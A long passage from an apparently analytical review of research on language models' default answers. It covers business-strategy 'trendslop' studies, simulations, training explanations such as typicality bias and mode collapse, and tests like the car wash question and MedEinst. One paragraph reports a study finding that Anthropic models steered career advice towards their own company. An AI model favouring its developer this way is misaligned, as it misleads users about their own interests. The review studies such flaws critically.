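| Exploration or exploitation | Look for new markets, or get more from the existing business |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | Decide at headquarters, or let local units decide |
| Short term or long term | Raise this quarter's earnings, or invest for several years |
| Competition or collaboration | Take customers from rivals, or enlarge the market with partners |
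| Radical or incremental innovation | Risk a disruptive change, or improve current products gradually |
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Charge more for a distinctive product, or sell a standard one cheaply |
| Automation or augmentation | Replace workers with technology, or use it to help them do more |

The researchers gave each of seven models each choice 50 times: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through its API. On most choices, the models strongly favoured the same option. They overwhelmingly chose differentiation over low cost, augmentation over automation, and the long term over the short term. They differed only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploration.

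Romasanta and colleagues then tried to change these defaults in two further sets of more than 15,000 trials each, using only ChatGPT running GPT-5. Rogelberg's article in Fortune describes seven models tested "across 15,000 simulations", which overstates the amount of evidence on the other models.

In one set of trials, the researchers varied the wording by reversing the order of the options, telling the model that it was the manager, asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward for success. None of these changes reduced the preference for differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2 per cent. On the other five choices, the answers shifted by 22 per cent on average, sometimes towards the default and sometimes away from it. Most of this shift came from reversing the order of the options, which made the usual answer 19 per cent less likely.

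In the other set, the researchers varied the company, giving ChatGPT anything from the name of an industry to a detailed description of an organisation, such as a technology start-up, a bank, a hospital or a traditional construction firm. This context changed the share of default answers by 11 per cent on average, again raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The researchers conclude that a model can appear to tailor its advice while steering different companies towards the same few fashionable strategies.

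When researchers let ChatGPT answer without choosing between two options, it often recommended doing both. They call this the "hybrid trap" because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up being neither.

### A leaning and a mistake

These results are good evidence that language models have a default answer. For most of the questions, though, the researchers had no way to know the right answer, so they could not tell whether the default was bad advice.

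Romasanta and colleagues write that a neutral model's answers would cluster near the middle. But an adviser who knows nothing about the companies asking does best by giving them all the answer that is right most often. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70 of every 100 companies. An adviser who always recommends it is right 70 times, one who tosses a coin is right 50 times, and one who recommends it to a random 70 per cent of companies is right 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). Nobody has established that differentiation is right for 70 per cent of companies. Romasanta and colleagues point to Walmart and Costco, which succeeded through low costs, but we can't tell from two successes how often that strategy works.

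The trials with added context are more relevant, because an adviser should take a company's circumstances into account. But describing a hospital instead of a bank changes the right answer only if the description contains a decisive fact. The article does not report any test of descriptions like that, such as one where experts agreed that the company had to compete on price. If ChatGPT had still recommended differentiation in such a case, that would have been a mistake. The average shift of 11 per cent also does not show how the shifts were distributed. Every description may have changed the answers slightly, or one in nine may have reversed them while the others had no effect.

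The researchers liken the models to new business graduates, but they did not put the seven choices to any graduates or consultants, so the study has no human baseline either. If ChatGPT often recommends combining the options when it is free to do so, the forced choices don't describe the advice that many managers receive. Such a recommendation isn't always an evasion, since a company can improve its current products while looking for new markets.

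An effect of option order, by contrast, is a fault whatever the right answer is. Listing "collaborate" before "compete" doesn't change a company's situation, so it shouldn't change the advice. *Value Leakage* (2026) applies the same logic to career advice. A user with an interesting job as a research engineer is offered better-paid but duller work leading a team, and asks the model to help him decide. The researchers swapped the names of the two employers, which they drew from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and compared the replies. All the Anthropic models showed a substantial bias towards their own company, the OpenAI models showed none, and Gemini showed a slight bias against its own. Only the names had changed, so the researchers could call the bias a fault without deciding which job the user should take.

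*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication of the trendslop study, got a different result on context. It reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four business choices, using three kinds of prompt. Asked in general terms, GPT-4o again favoured the fashionable options, but when the prompt described a specific organisation, it reversed its recommendation and stated the new one more firmly. Claude was harder to redirect. When the prompt told the models which side to argue for, Claude failed to comply in 75 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5 per cent. With only about ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt, the pilot is too small to settle how often context matters, but it gives a reason not to extend the finding about GPT-5 to every model.

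### Business advice scored against results

Researchers need a standard to score advice against, and expert opinion is the easiest to obtain. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of start-up strategies had a correlation of 0.52 with those of expert judges. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) points out that the model and the experts could agree because they share the same biases. This is a particular concern here because the complaint about models is that they repeat popular opinion.

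A business simulation avoids this problem by calculating the consequences of each decision. Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on a teaching exercise about a battery company. At the start, the company earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established technology and about 20 per cent from a new one. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between the two. The researchers disguised the exercise so that models could not recognise it from their training data. They combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score, and compared the models with 249 MBA students who had previously played it.

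Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place. Stronger general models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below the students' average. They made high profits but invested too little in the new technology.

This is the opposite of the trendslop study's result, in which ChatGPT strongly favoured exploration when it had to choose between two words. When given a budget and sales figures, GPT-5 protected the existing business. A model's preference between abstract strategies is evidently a poor predictor of what it will do in a concrete case. The low scores also depend on how the researchers defined success. The later models would have scored higher if the only measure had been profit over the eight rounds.

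*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were too cautious. The researchers gave five models 13 scenarios in which a chief executive moves money between business units after hearing conflicting advice from four colleagues. For most scenarios, they accepted several strategies, each with its own range of amounts. The most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. In one scenario, a company had enough cash for 8.2 months and a unit in a fast-growing market. The two best plans moved 12 and 14 per cent of resources, while two others moved only 6 and 7 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21 per cent, which was more than the company's finances allowed.

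Claude 3.5 Haiku was too timid in another scenario, where a sudden shock cut the market of a favoured unit by 35 per cent. It moved 3 per cent of resources, while the best-scoring plan moved 22 per cent. The model was therefore too bold in one scenario and too cautious in another, so a consistent bias in either direction cannot explain both errors. All five models were small or old, each tried each scenario once, and no people took the test, so the results provide little evidence of how the best current models or human executives would perform.

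Two simulations that compared models with people gave mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two senior finance professionals kept a simulated company alive in every trial and scored $152.2 million. The best model scored $78.8 million and kept the company alive in 80 per cent of trials. The professionals checked the accounts regularly and raised money rarely, but in larger amounts. The ranking of the models was odd, because the best was a small version of Qwen3.5, while the company survived only 20 per cent of trials under a version more than forty times as large. heise online's *AI as boss* reports an older experiment at Cambridge in which GPT-4o ran a simulated car company. It did better on key business figures than the 344 students and bank managers who played the same game, but it coped badly with market shocks.

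The strongest result in the models' favour comes from a study of real ventures. Csaszar and colleagues took 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models compared each pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, which keeps an order effect like the one in the trendslop study from favouring either project. The researchers asked 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to judge the same projects.

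The researchers then compared the predicted rankings with the money each project raised. The human evaluators' rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the money raised, while several leading models exceeded 0.60 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74. Gemini ordered about 79 per cent of the pairs of projects correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for the best human forecaster.

Here the models judged cases they could not have seen before better than experienced people did. Knowledge of common patterns may have helped, because success on Kickstarter depends on what thousands of ordinary backers like. But predicting which project will raise the most money is a different task from advising a founder what to change, and no founder acted on these forecasts. Few studies have measured what happened to real businesses after their owners received a model's advice. One is a field experiment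 with entrepreneurs in Kenya, discussed in the section on relying on advice at work.

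## Why models give the usual answer

A model might give the usual answer because that answer was common in its training text, because the people who rated its replies preferred familiar ones, or because the question contained too few facts to justify anything else. Researchers disagree about whether the tendency begins in pretraining or post-training. These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Users can supply missing facts, but only developers can change what a model learns from ratings.

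### Frequency in the training text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, proposed studying language models the way biologists study animals, by asking what problem shaped them. Clark's nutcracker, for example, relies on seeds it buried months earlier, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than a related bird that relies less on buried seeds. The main problem that shaped language models was predicting the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do best on common tasks with probable answers, even where probability should make no difference, as in arithmetic.

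In tests, GPT-4 was more accurate when the task was common and when the correct answer was a likely one. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, it correctly answered 622.4. It answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation that is no harder but that people seldom write down. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. With a rarer cipher, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". These results concern accuracy on known tasks and don't establish that a next-word predictor can never produce anything new.

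The effect weakened once OpenAI began training models to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an early reasoning model. It did about as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones, scoring, for example, 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent at forming them from the second letters. But the gap returned on harder versions, and accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding components that run program code. Many harnesses now do this, and a decoding program works equally well however improbable the message is. This solution doesn't extend to questions such as whether to leave a partner, because nobody can write a program that answers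 them.

Models from 2025 still favoured well-known names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how famous each option was. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8 to 55.4 per cent.

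The paper's correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a famous option is weaker evidence than it looks. Every wrong option in those questions is more famous than the right one, so any mistake counts as a preference for fame. Several smaller models were no less accurate on these questions than on the ordinary ones. Another result, from 22 small and medium-sized open models, is more relevant to unusual cases. When the right answer was "None of the above", the models chose it only 11 per cent of the time and picked the most famous name 34 per cent of the time.

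Most companies don't publish their training text, which makes it hard for researchers to connect such preferences to it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the text, then had the model judge which of two was more popular. For the larger of two OLMo models, the resulting ranking correlated with the counts at about 0.80. Wikipedia page views correlated with the same counts at 0.76, so the effects of frequency in the text and fame in the world are hard to separate. Frequency is also reasonable evidence of popularity. It would be a poor guide to which supplier or treatment suits a particular case, but the researchers did not test questions of that kind.

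None of these studies counted how often the training text recommends one course of action over another, so they bear on advice only indirectly. Frequency also doesn't explain how dominant a default answer becomes. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas, although a large collection of web text mentions all fifty. Claude 4 Sonnet could still list the states with probabilities close to their shares in that text. The model had therefore kept the information about the other 48 states, so something else must explain why it rarely named them.

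### Ratings that favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues attribute models' usual answers to the preferences of the people who rate replies during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to think text is more truthful when it is easy to process. If raters share this preference, which the researchers call typicality bias, a model learns to produce familiar text even when an unfamiliar reply would be just as good.

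To test this, they used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how typical each reply was by calculating its probability under two large pretrained models. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a reply's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

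The researchers also checked four other collections of preferences. Depending on the collection and the model, the preferred reply was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. GPT-4 made the choices in one collection, so the preference for familiar text isn't confined to people.

A fairly small bias of this kind can have a large effect, because of how training uses the ratings. Let p(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a reply y, and q(y) the reply's true quality. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

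r(y) = q(y) + α ln p(y)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and it is closer to zero for probable replies, so they lose less reward.

Training looks for new probabilities, π(y), that earn a high average reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, which keeps the text coherent. Training then maximises

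Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / p(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This has the same form as the penalty, except that it measures the distance from p(y) exp(r(y)/β) instead of from p(y). It reaches its best value when π(y) is proportional to that expression. Putting in the biased reward gives

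π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Each reply's probability is then raised to the power 1 + α/β, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Without typicality bias, α is zero, the exponent is 1 and the shares stay as they were. With any positive bias, the exponent is above 1 and the common replies gain at the expense of the rare ones.

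Suppose three equally good replies start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and α equals β, so that the exponent is 2:

| Reply | Share before | Share squared | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate by email | 50% | 0.25 | 66% |
| Negotiate by phone | 30% | 0.09 | 24% |
| Ask for more holiday | 20% | 0.04 | 11% |

The squares add up to 0.38. Dividing each square by this total gives the last column, which adds up to 101 because of rounding. The effective number of replies falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With an exponent of 4, the shares would be 87, 11 and 2 per cent. An exponent of 2 changes the shares in the same way as a temperature of 0.5, but training has built the change into the model's parameters.

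The formula also applies when an unusual reply is better. Without bias, the third reply becomes as probable as the first when its quality is higher by β × ln(50/20), or 0.92β. With an exponent of 2, it needs twice that advantage. By raising this threshold, typicality bias can make a model less accurate as well as more repetitive.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other, but they used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so their estimates can't go directly into the exponent. Two replies with equal scores for correctness can also differ in clarity. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects quality rather than bias. The test also measures how typical the text is, which can differ from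 how typical the advice is. Raters might well like an unusual recommendation written in familiar phrases.

### Narrowing without a taste for the familiar

Training can also produce a strong default when raters don't prefer familiar text. Suppose 55 per cent of them prefer a reply that recommends negotiating and 45 per cent prefer one that recommends accepting. The usual method of turning such votes into rewards gives "negotiate" a reward that is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the two replies start out equally probable and β is 0.1, training makes "negotiate" about 7.4 times as probable as "accept", so the model chooses it over "accept" 88 per cent of the time.

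*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward the usual answer to the goal of maximising average reward. A model achieves this goal by always giving its highest-scoring reply, and the goal doesn't reward variety. The penalty for drifting from the pretrained model counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. Equal rewards wouldn't restore variety either, because the formula then preserves the pretrained model's proportions, so the most common answer stays the most common. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related argument that, with a weak penalty or equal rewards, the usual training objective itself tends to favour a narrow set of answers.

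*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that a one-sided training signal is enough to give a model a default answer. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. They trained some copies of a model towards one side and other copies towards the opposite side. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics left out of the training. This happened even when a model had originally leaned the other way, which typicality bias can't explain. The training was deliberately extreme, though, and commercial post-training mixes many aims.

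Typicality bias is therefore one plausible cause among several. The HelpSteer test shows that the bias exists in ratings, but it did not measure how much of a finished model's repetition the bias causes. Researchers could measure this by training two copies of a model by the same method, one on ordinary ratings and one on ratings with the bias removed, and comparing how varied their advice is.

### Pretraining or post-training

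Ratings can't fully explain the repetition if it appears before models are trained on them. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their usual answers in pretraining and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. They first tested four open models at successive stages of post-training, using the same 100 questions as the Artificial Hivemind study. When the models had learned only from demonstrations, each model's replies to the same question already had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.81. By the end of training, the range was 0.81 to 0.84.

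This first result is weaker than it appears. Two of the four models scored 0.71 and 0.73 after demonstrations, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for replies with different ideas, so their replies may still have been quite varied at that point. The test also left out the pretrained models, which can't follow instructions reliably.

Fortier and colleagues then ran a more informative experiment, training a small pretrained Llama model on 950 general demonstrations and 30 examples of metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics tested later. The model still repeated certain images. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 per cent of the model's metaphors for that topic. For time, that image was a river. Adding one example of the most common image for each topic to the training data raised the average to 69 per cent. Adding one implausible example, such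 as time as a sandwich, had almost no effect, and the model never used the sandwich. It took five to seven copies of that example before the model used the image regularly.

The researchers also tested pretrained models by having them continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, 87 per cent of Llama's metaphors were rivers, and 85 per cent of OLMo's were thieves. After three well-known sample metaphors, 82 per cent of Llama's answers were rivers, compared with 27 per cent after three less conventional ones. The pretrained models could therefore give varied answers, but their answers were narrower when the preceding text sounded like an assistant.

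This is good evidence that a model can have a favourite answer before post-training, although it comes from metaphors on five topics and from small models. It doesn't show that frequency alone creates the favourites. In a preliminary check, how often an image appeared in the training text did not predict which answers would dominate. Pretraining text now also includes material that other models wrote, so a favourite that exists before post-training could still come from chatbots. Jiang and colleagues suggest such material as one possible reason why models from different companies give similar answers, but say the exact causes remain unclear.

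Other evidence gives post-training a larger role. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of OLMo 3 through 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They measured variety by how far apart the embeddings of 16 replies were. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety:

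| Version of OLMo 3 | Demonstrations | Preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from demonstrations written by only two other models, and its answers lost most of their variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think version after this loss and then learned from demonstrations from more sources, which restored some of the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that training on demonstrations can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The choice of demonstrations evidently matters at least as much as the type of training.

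Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with only correct replies, on tasks with checkable answers, 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained in mathematics. Less than 10 per cent remained on one programming test, where most of the lost replies had been wrong. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think. Nobody can divide the loss of variety in advice this way, because advice has no set of correct answers to check it against.

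The two sets of findings may both be right. Fortier and colleagues found that a few words of assistant-style text were enough to narrow a pretrained model's answers. Some of the drop that Karouzos and colleagues measured may therefore come from OLMo learning to write like an assistant, which brings out favourites it already had. But post-training can also change a model's favourites, since Dierking and colleagues reversed a model's leaning with enough one-sided examples. The resulting preferences can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time when every option should have been equally likely. For some questions, the favourite was over a million times as probable as an alternative. Even at a temperature of 2, such a favourite would still be about 1,100 times as probable.

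Pretraining probably supplies the candidates for a default answer, and post-training largely determines which one the model favors and how strongly. For OLMo, much of the narrowing in the range of answers came before any training on preferred answers, so raters' tastes can't have caused that part directly. They may have caused it indirectly, because the models that wrote OLMo's demonstrations had themselves been post-trained.

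### Questions that contain few facts

The usual answer is sometimes the best one available because the question doesn't include the details that would justify a different one. If someone asks only "Should I negotiate my salary?", an adviser has to choose one answer for everyone who might have sent those words, and "negotiate" suits the 90 in 100 who have an ordinary offer.

The most common right answer isn't always the best guess, however, because mistakes can differ in cost. Suppose negotiating gains £2,000 for someone with an ordinary offer, and costs someone with the fixed-salary letter a job worth £30,000. On average, telling everyone to negotiate then loses money:

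0.9 × £2,000 − 0.1 × £30,000 = −£1,200

It would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 6 in 100 people had such a letter. It would be better to advise negotiating unless the letter rules it out, or to ask what the letter says. A short question can justify a general answer, but the answer should still mention the fact that would reverse it.

The usual answer is no longer justified once the user has supplied a fact that calls for a different one. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default, but should change it when it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, the ability to follow a different perspective when the user asks for it. A model can have one problem without the other, but in their experiments one-sided training caused both. The models increasingly failed to follow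 the opposite view even when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. Extra training in recognising the two views restored much of the models' steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

To tell whether a default answer comes from missing information or a fault in the model, a researcher can ask the short question, then add a decisive fact and ask again. If the recommendation changes as it should, the first answer may have been a sensible guess. If it stays the same, lack of information can't be the reason. Dierking and colleagues told models which values to follow, which is easier than working out what a clause in a letter implies, so a model could pass their test and still fail this one.

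Most studies of repetition don't allow this comparison. Jiang and colleagues collected single-message questions of 15 to 200 characters, which left little room for facts about the asker. The repetition they found in advice could partly reflect this lack of detail. Missing details are a weaker explanation for why models kept comparing time to a river, because no fact about the user would make that the right metaphor.

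The Reddit posts in the studies of personal advice were detailed, so a lack of detail can't fully explain why models replied to them in much the same way. But neither those studies nor the trendslop study added or changed a fact known to be decisive, so they couldn't show whether the models had ignored one.

A failure on such a test would show that the fault lies in the model, but not whether frequency, ratings or some other part of training caused it. To find the cause, researchers need the training text and copies of the model from each stage of training. They have both for OLMo but not for the leading commercial models, so the best evidence about causes comes from models much weaker than the ones most people ask for advice.

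## Cases that resemble familiar ones but need a different answer

Researchers take a problem that models usually solve, change a fact in a way known to reverse the right answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too. The studies of advice lacked such a change. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023, when they gave models counterfactual tasks such as adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10.

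A model can follow a well-known pattern even when the prompt contains a fact that should change the answer. When a job offer fixes the salary, the clause saying so has to outweigh everything else that makes "negotiate" a probable answer. If the clause has too little influence, the model recommends negotiating, and may even mention the clause while doing so.

People make a similar error, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. They tend to apply a practised method to a problem that needs a different one. In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. They could solve the first few by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. A later puzzle had jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units, with a target of 25. The practised method leaves 42 units, while filling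 the first jar and pouring off 3 leaves 25. Many people who had practised the longer method didn't see the shorter one.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but most chatbots recommended walking.

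Nearly all advice about 50-metre trips is for people who only have to get themselves there, and walking is sensible for them. The question gives the distance, but the reader has to infer that the car must make the trip too. Models that recommended walking typically explained that it saves fuel and is better for the environment, which is true but irrelevant.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked all 53 the car wash question through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. When each was asked once, 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models chose driving every time. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the user might need to take the car through an automatic wash,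 but still recommended walking.

A right answer could also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving the first time, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it gave the same reasons but recommended walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They calculated a score

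s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

which is positive when a model favours walking. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, and was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car was one influence among several, and over short distances the habit of recommending a walk was stronger.

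The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the question. It was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, with a score of only 0.9 even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away. The car lowered the score by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model chose driving only once in ten attempts.

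### The opposite mistake

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without taking into account that the car has to be there. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash would reveal this, because walking is then the better answer.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a few words. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version before the researchers accepted a pair. Ten models, in their versions of July 2026, then answered each scenario seven times by choosing between two options. The table shows how often some of them chose the option that the constraint requires, such as driving:

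| | When the constraint applied | When it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The gap between the columns measures case sensitivity, which is how much a recommendation changes when a decisive fact changes. It was 88 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82 for Claude Opus 4.6, 61 for GPT-5.4 and 87 for people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the test scenarios.

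Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but the second column shows that it often took a precaution the case didn't call for, like hiring a van to move a lamp. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real constraint. Taking an unneeded precaution is safer than missing a real constraint, but the client still pays for a van they don't need.

Cases like the car wash, where an object had to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models chose correctly in 73 per cent of them on average, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of constraint. For an errand to have new tyres fitted across the street, the models correctly recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

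### Facts that models know but don't use

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash a car, and got no correct answers. When a prompt made the model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. The prompt added no facts about the car, so the model must have supplied the fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

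A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that this four-part prompt was much less effective inside longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the four-part prompt alone. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts like those in commercial products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

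*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of overlooked facts. It uses 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Numbers and procedural details made each one look like an ordinary planning problem. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5 per cent, and the weakest of the 12 models, MiniMax-M2.7, in 8.8 per cent. These rates don't represent everyday performance, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed. The finding that models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers is more useful for understanding their advice.

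In some replies, the model recognised the problem but carried out the request anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 21.7 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four other models and asked about the overlooked fact on its own. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the framing of a task suppresses knowledge that the model has. But they retested only cases in which the model had already shown some awareness of the problem, so we can infer little about replies that never raised it, which made up 31 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

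### When the decisive fact is in the text

Documents at work often state the decisive fact, so a model doesn't have to infer it. This doesn't remove the risk.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, October 2025) tested 11 models, all from May 2025 or earlier, on altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and riddles. Leading models solved the originals almost perfectly. The researchers changed conditions or numbers to make 149 variants with different answers. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 per cent and GPT-4o 29.5 per cent. Five small open models solved between 22 and 50 per cent. Models often confidently gave the original puzzle's solution, an error the researchers call "phantom recall".

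Some of the variants are strange enough to confuse a careful reader too. In one familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. A variant takes place on a hot, rainy day, which rules out ice, and asks how the dog crossed without wetting its fur. The researchers later reworded it to ask whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. They rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants in this way. Low scores on the original wordings may therefore be partly due to unclear riddles.

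*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical test named after the Einstellung effect, contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the evidence that separates one disease from its closest alternative, so the correct diagnosis changes. A model shows the effect if it diagnoses the first patient correctly and then gives the second patient the same diagnosis.

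The published rates for January 2026 make it possible to work out what happened to the second patient whenever a model had diagnosed the first one correctly:

| Model | First patient correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to the right one | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

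GPT-5 ignored the key symptoms completely in more than 35 per cent of its errors. In other errors, it acknowledged them but did not analyse them enough or explained them away. Trap rates were high for diseases such as pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, whose symptoms overlap with those of much more common conditions.

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models fall into the trap more often because they have learned the usual associations better. The results only partly support this. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also diagnosed both patients correctly in 15.8 per cent of pairs, more than any other model working without additional software. A model can also avoid the trap by making a different mistake. The small medical model Lingshu-7B, for example, had one of the lowest trap rates, 37 per cent, but got only 3.2 per cent of pairs right.

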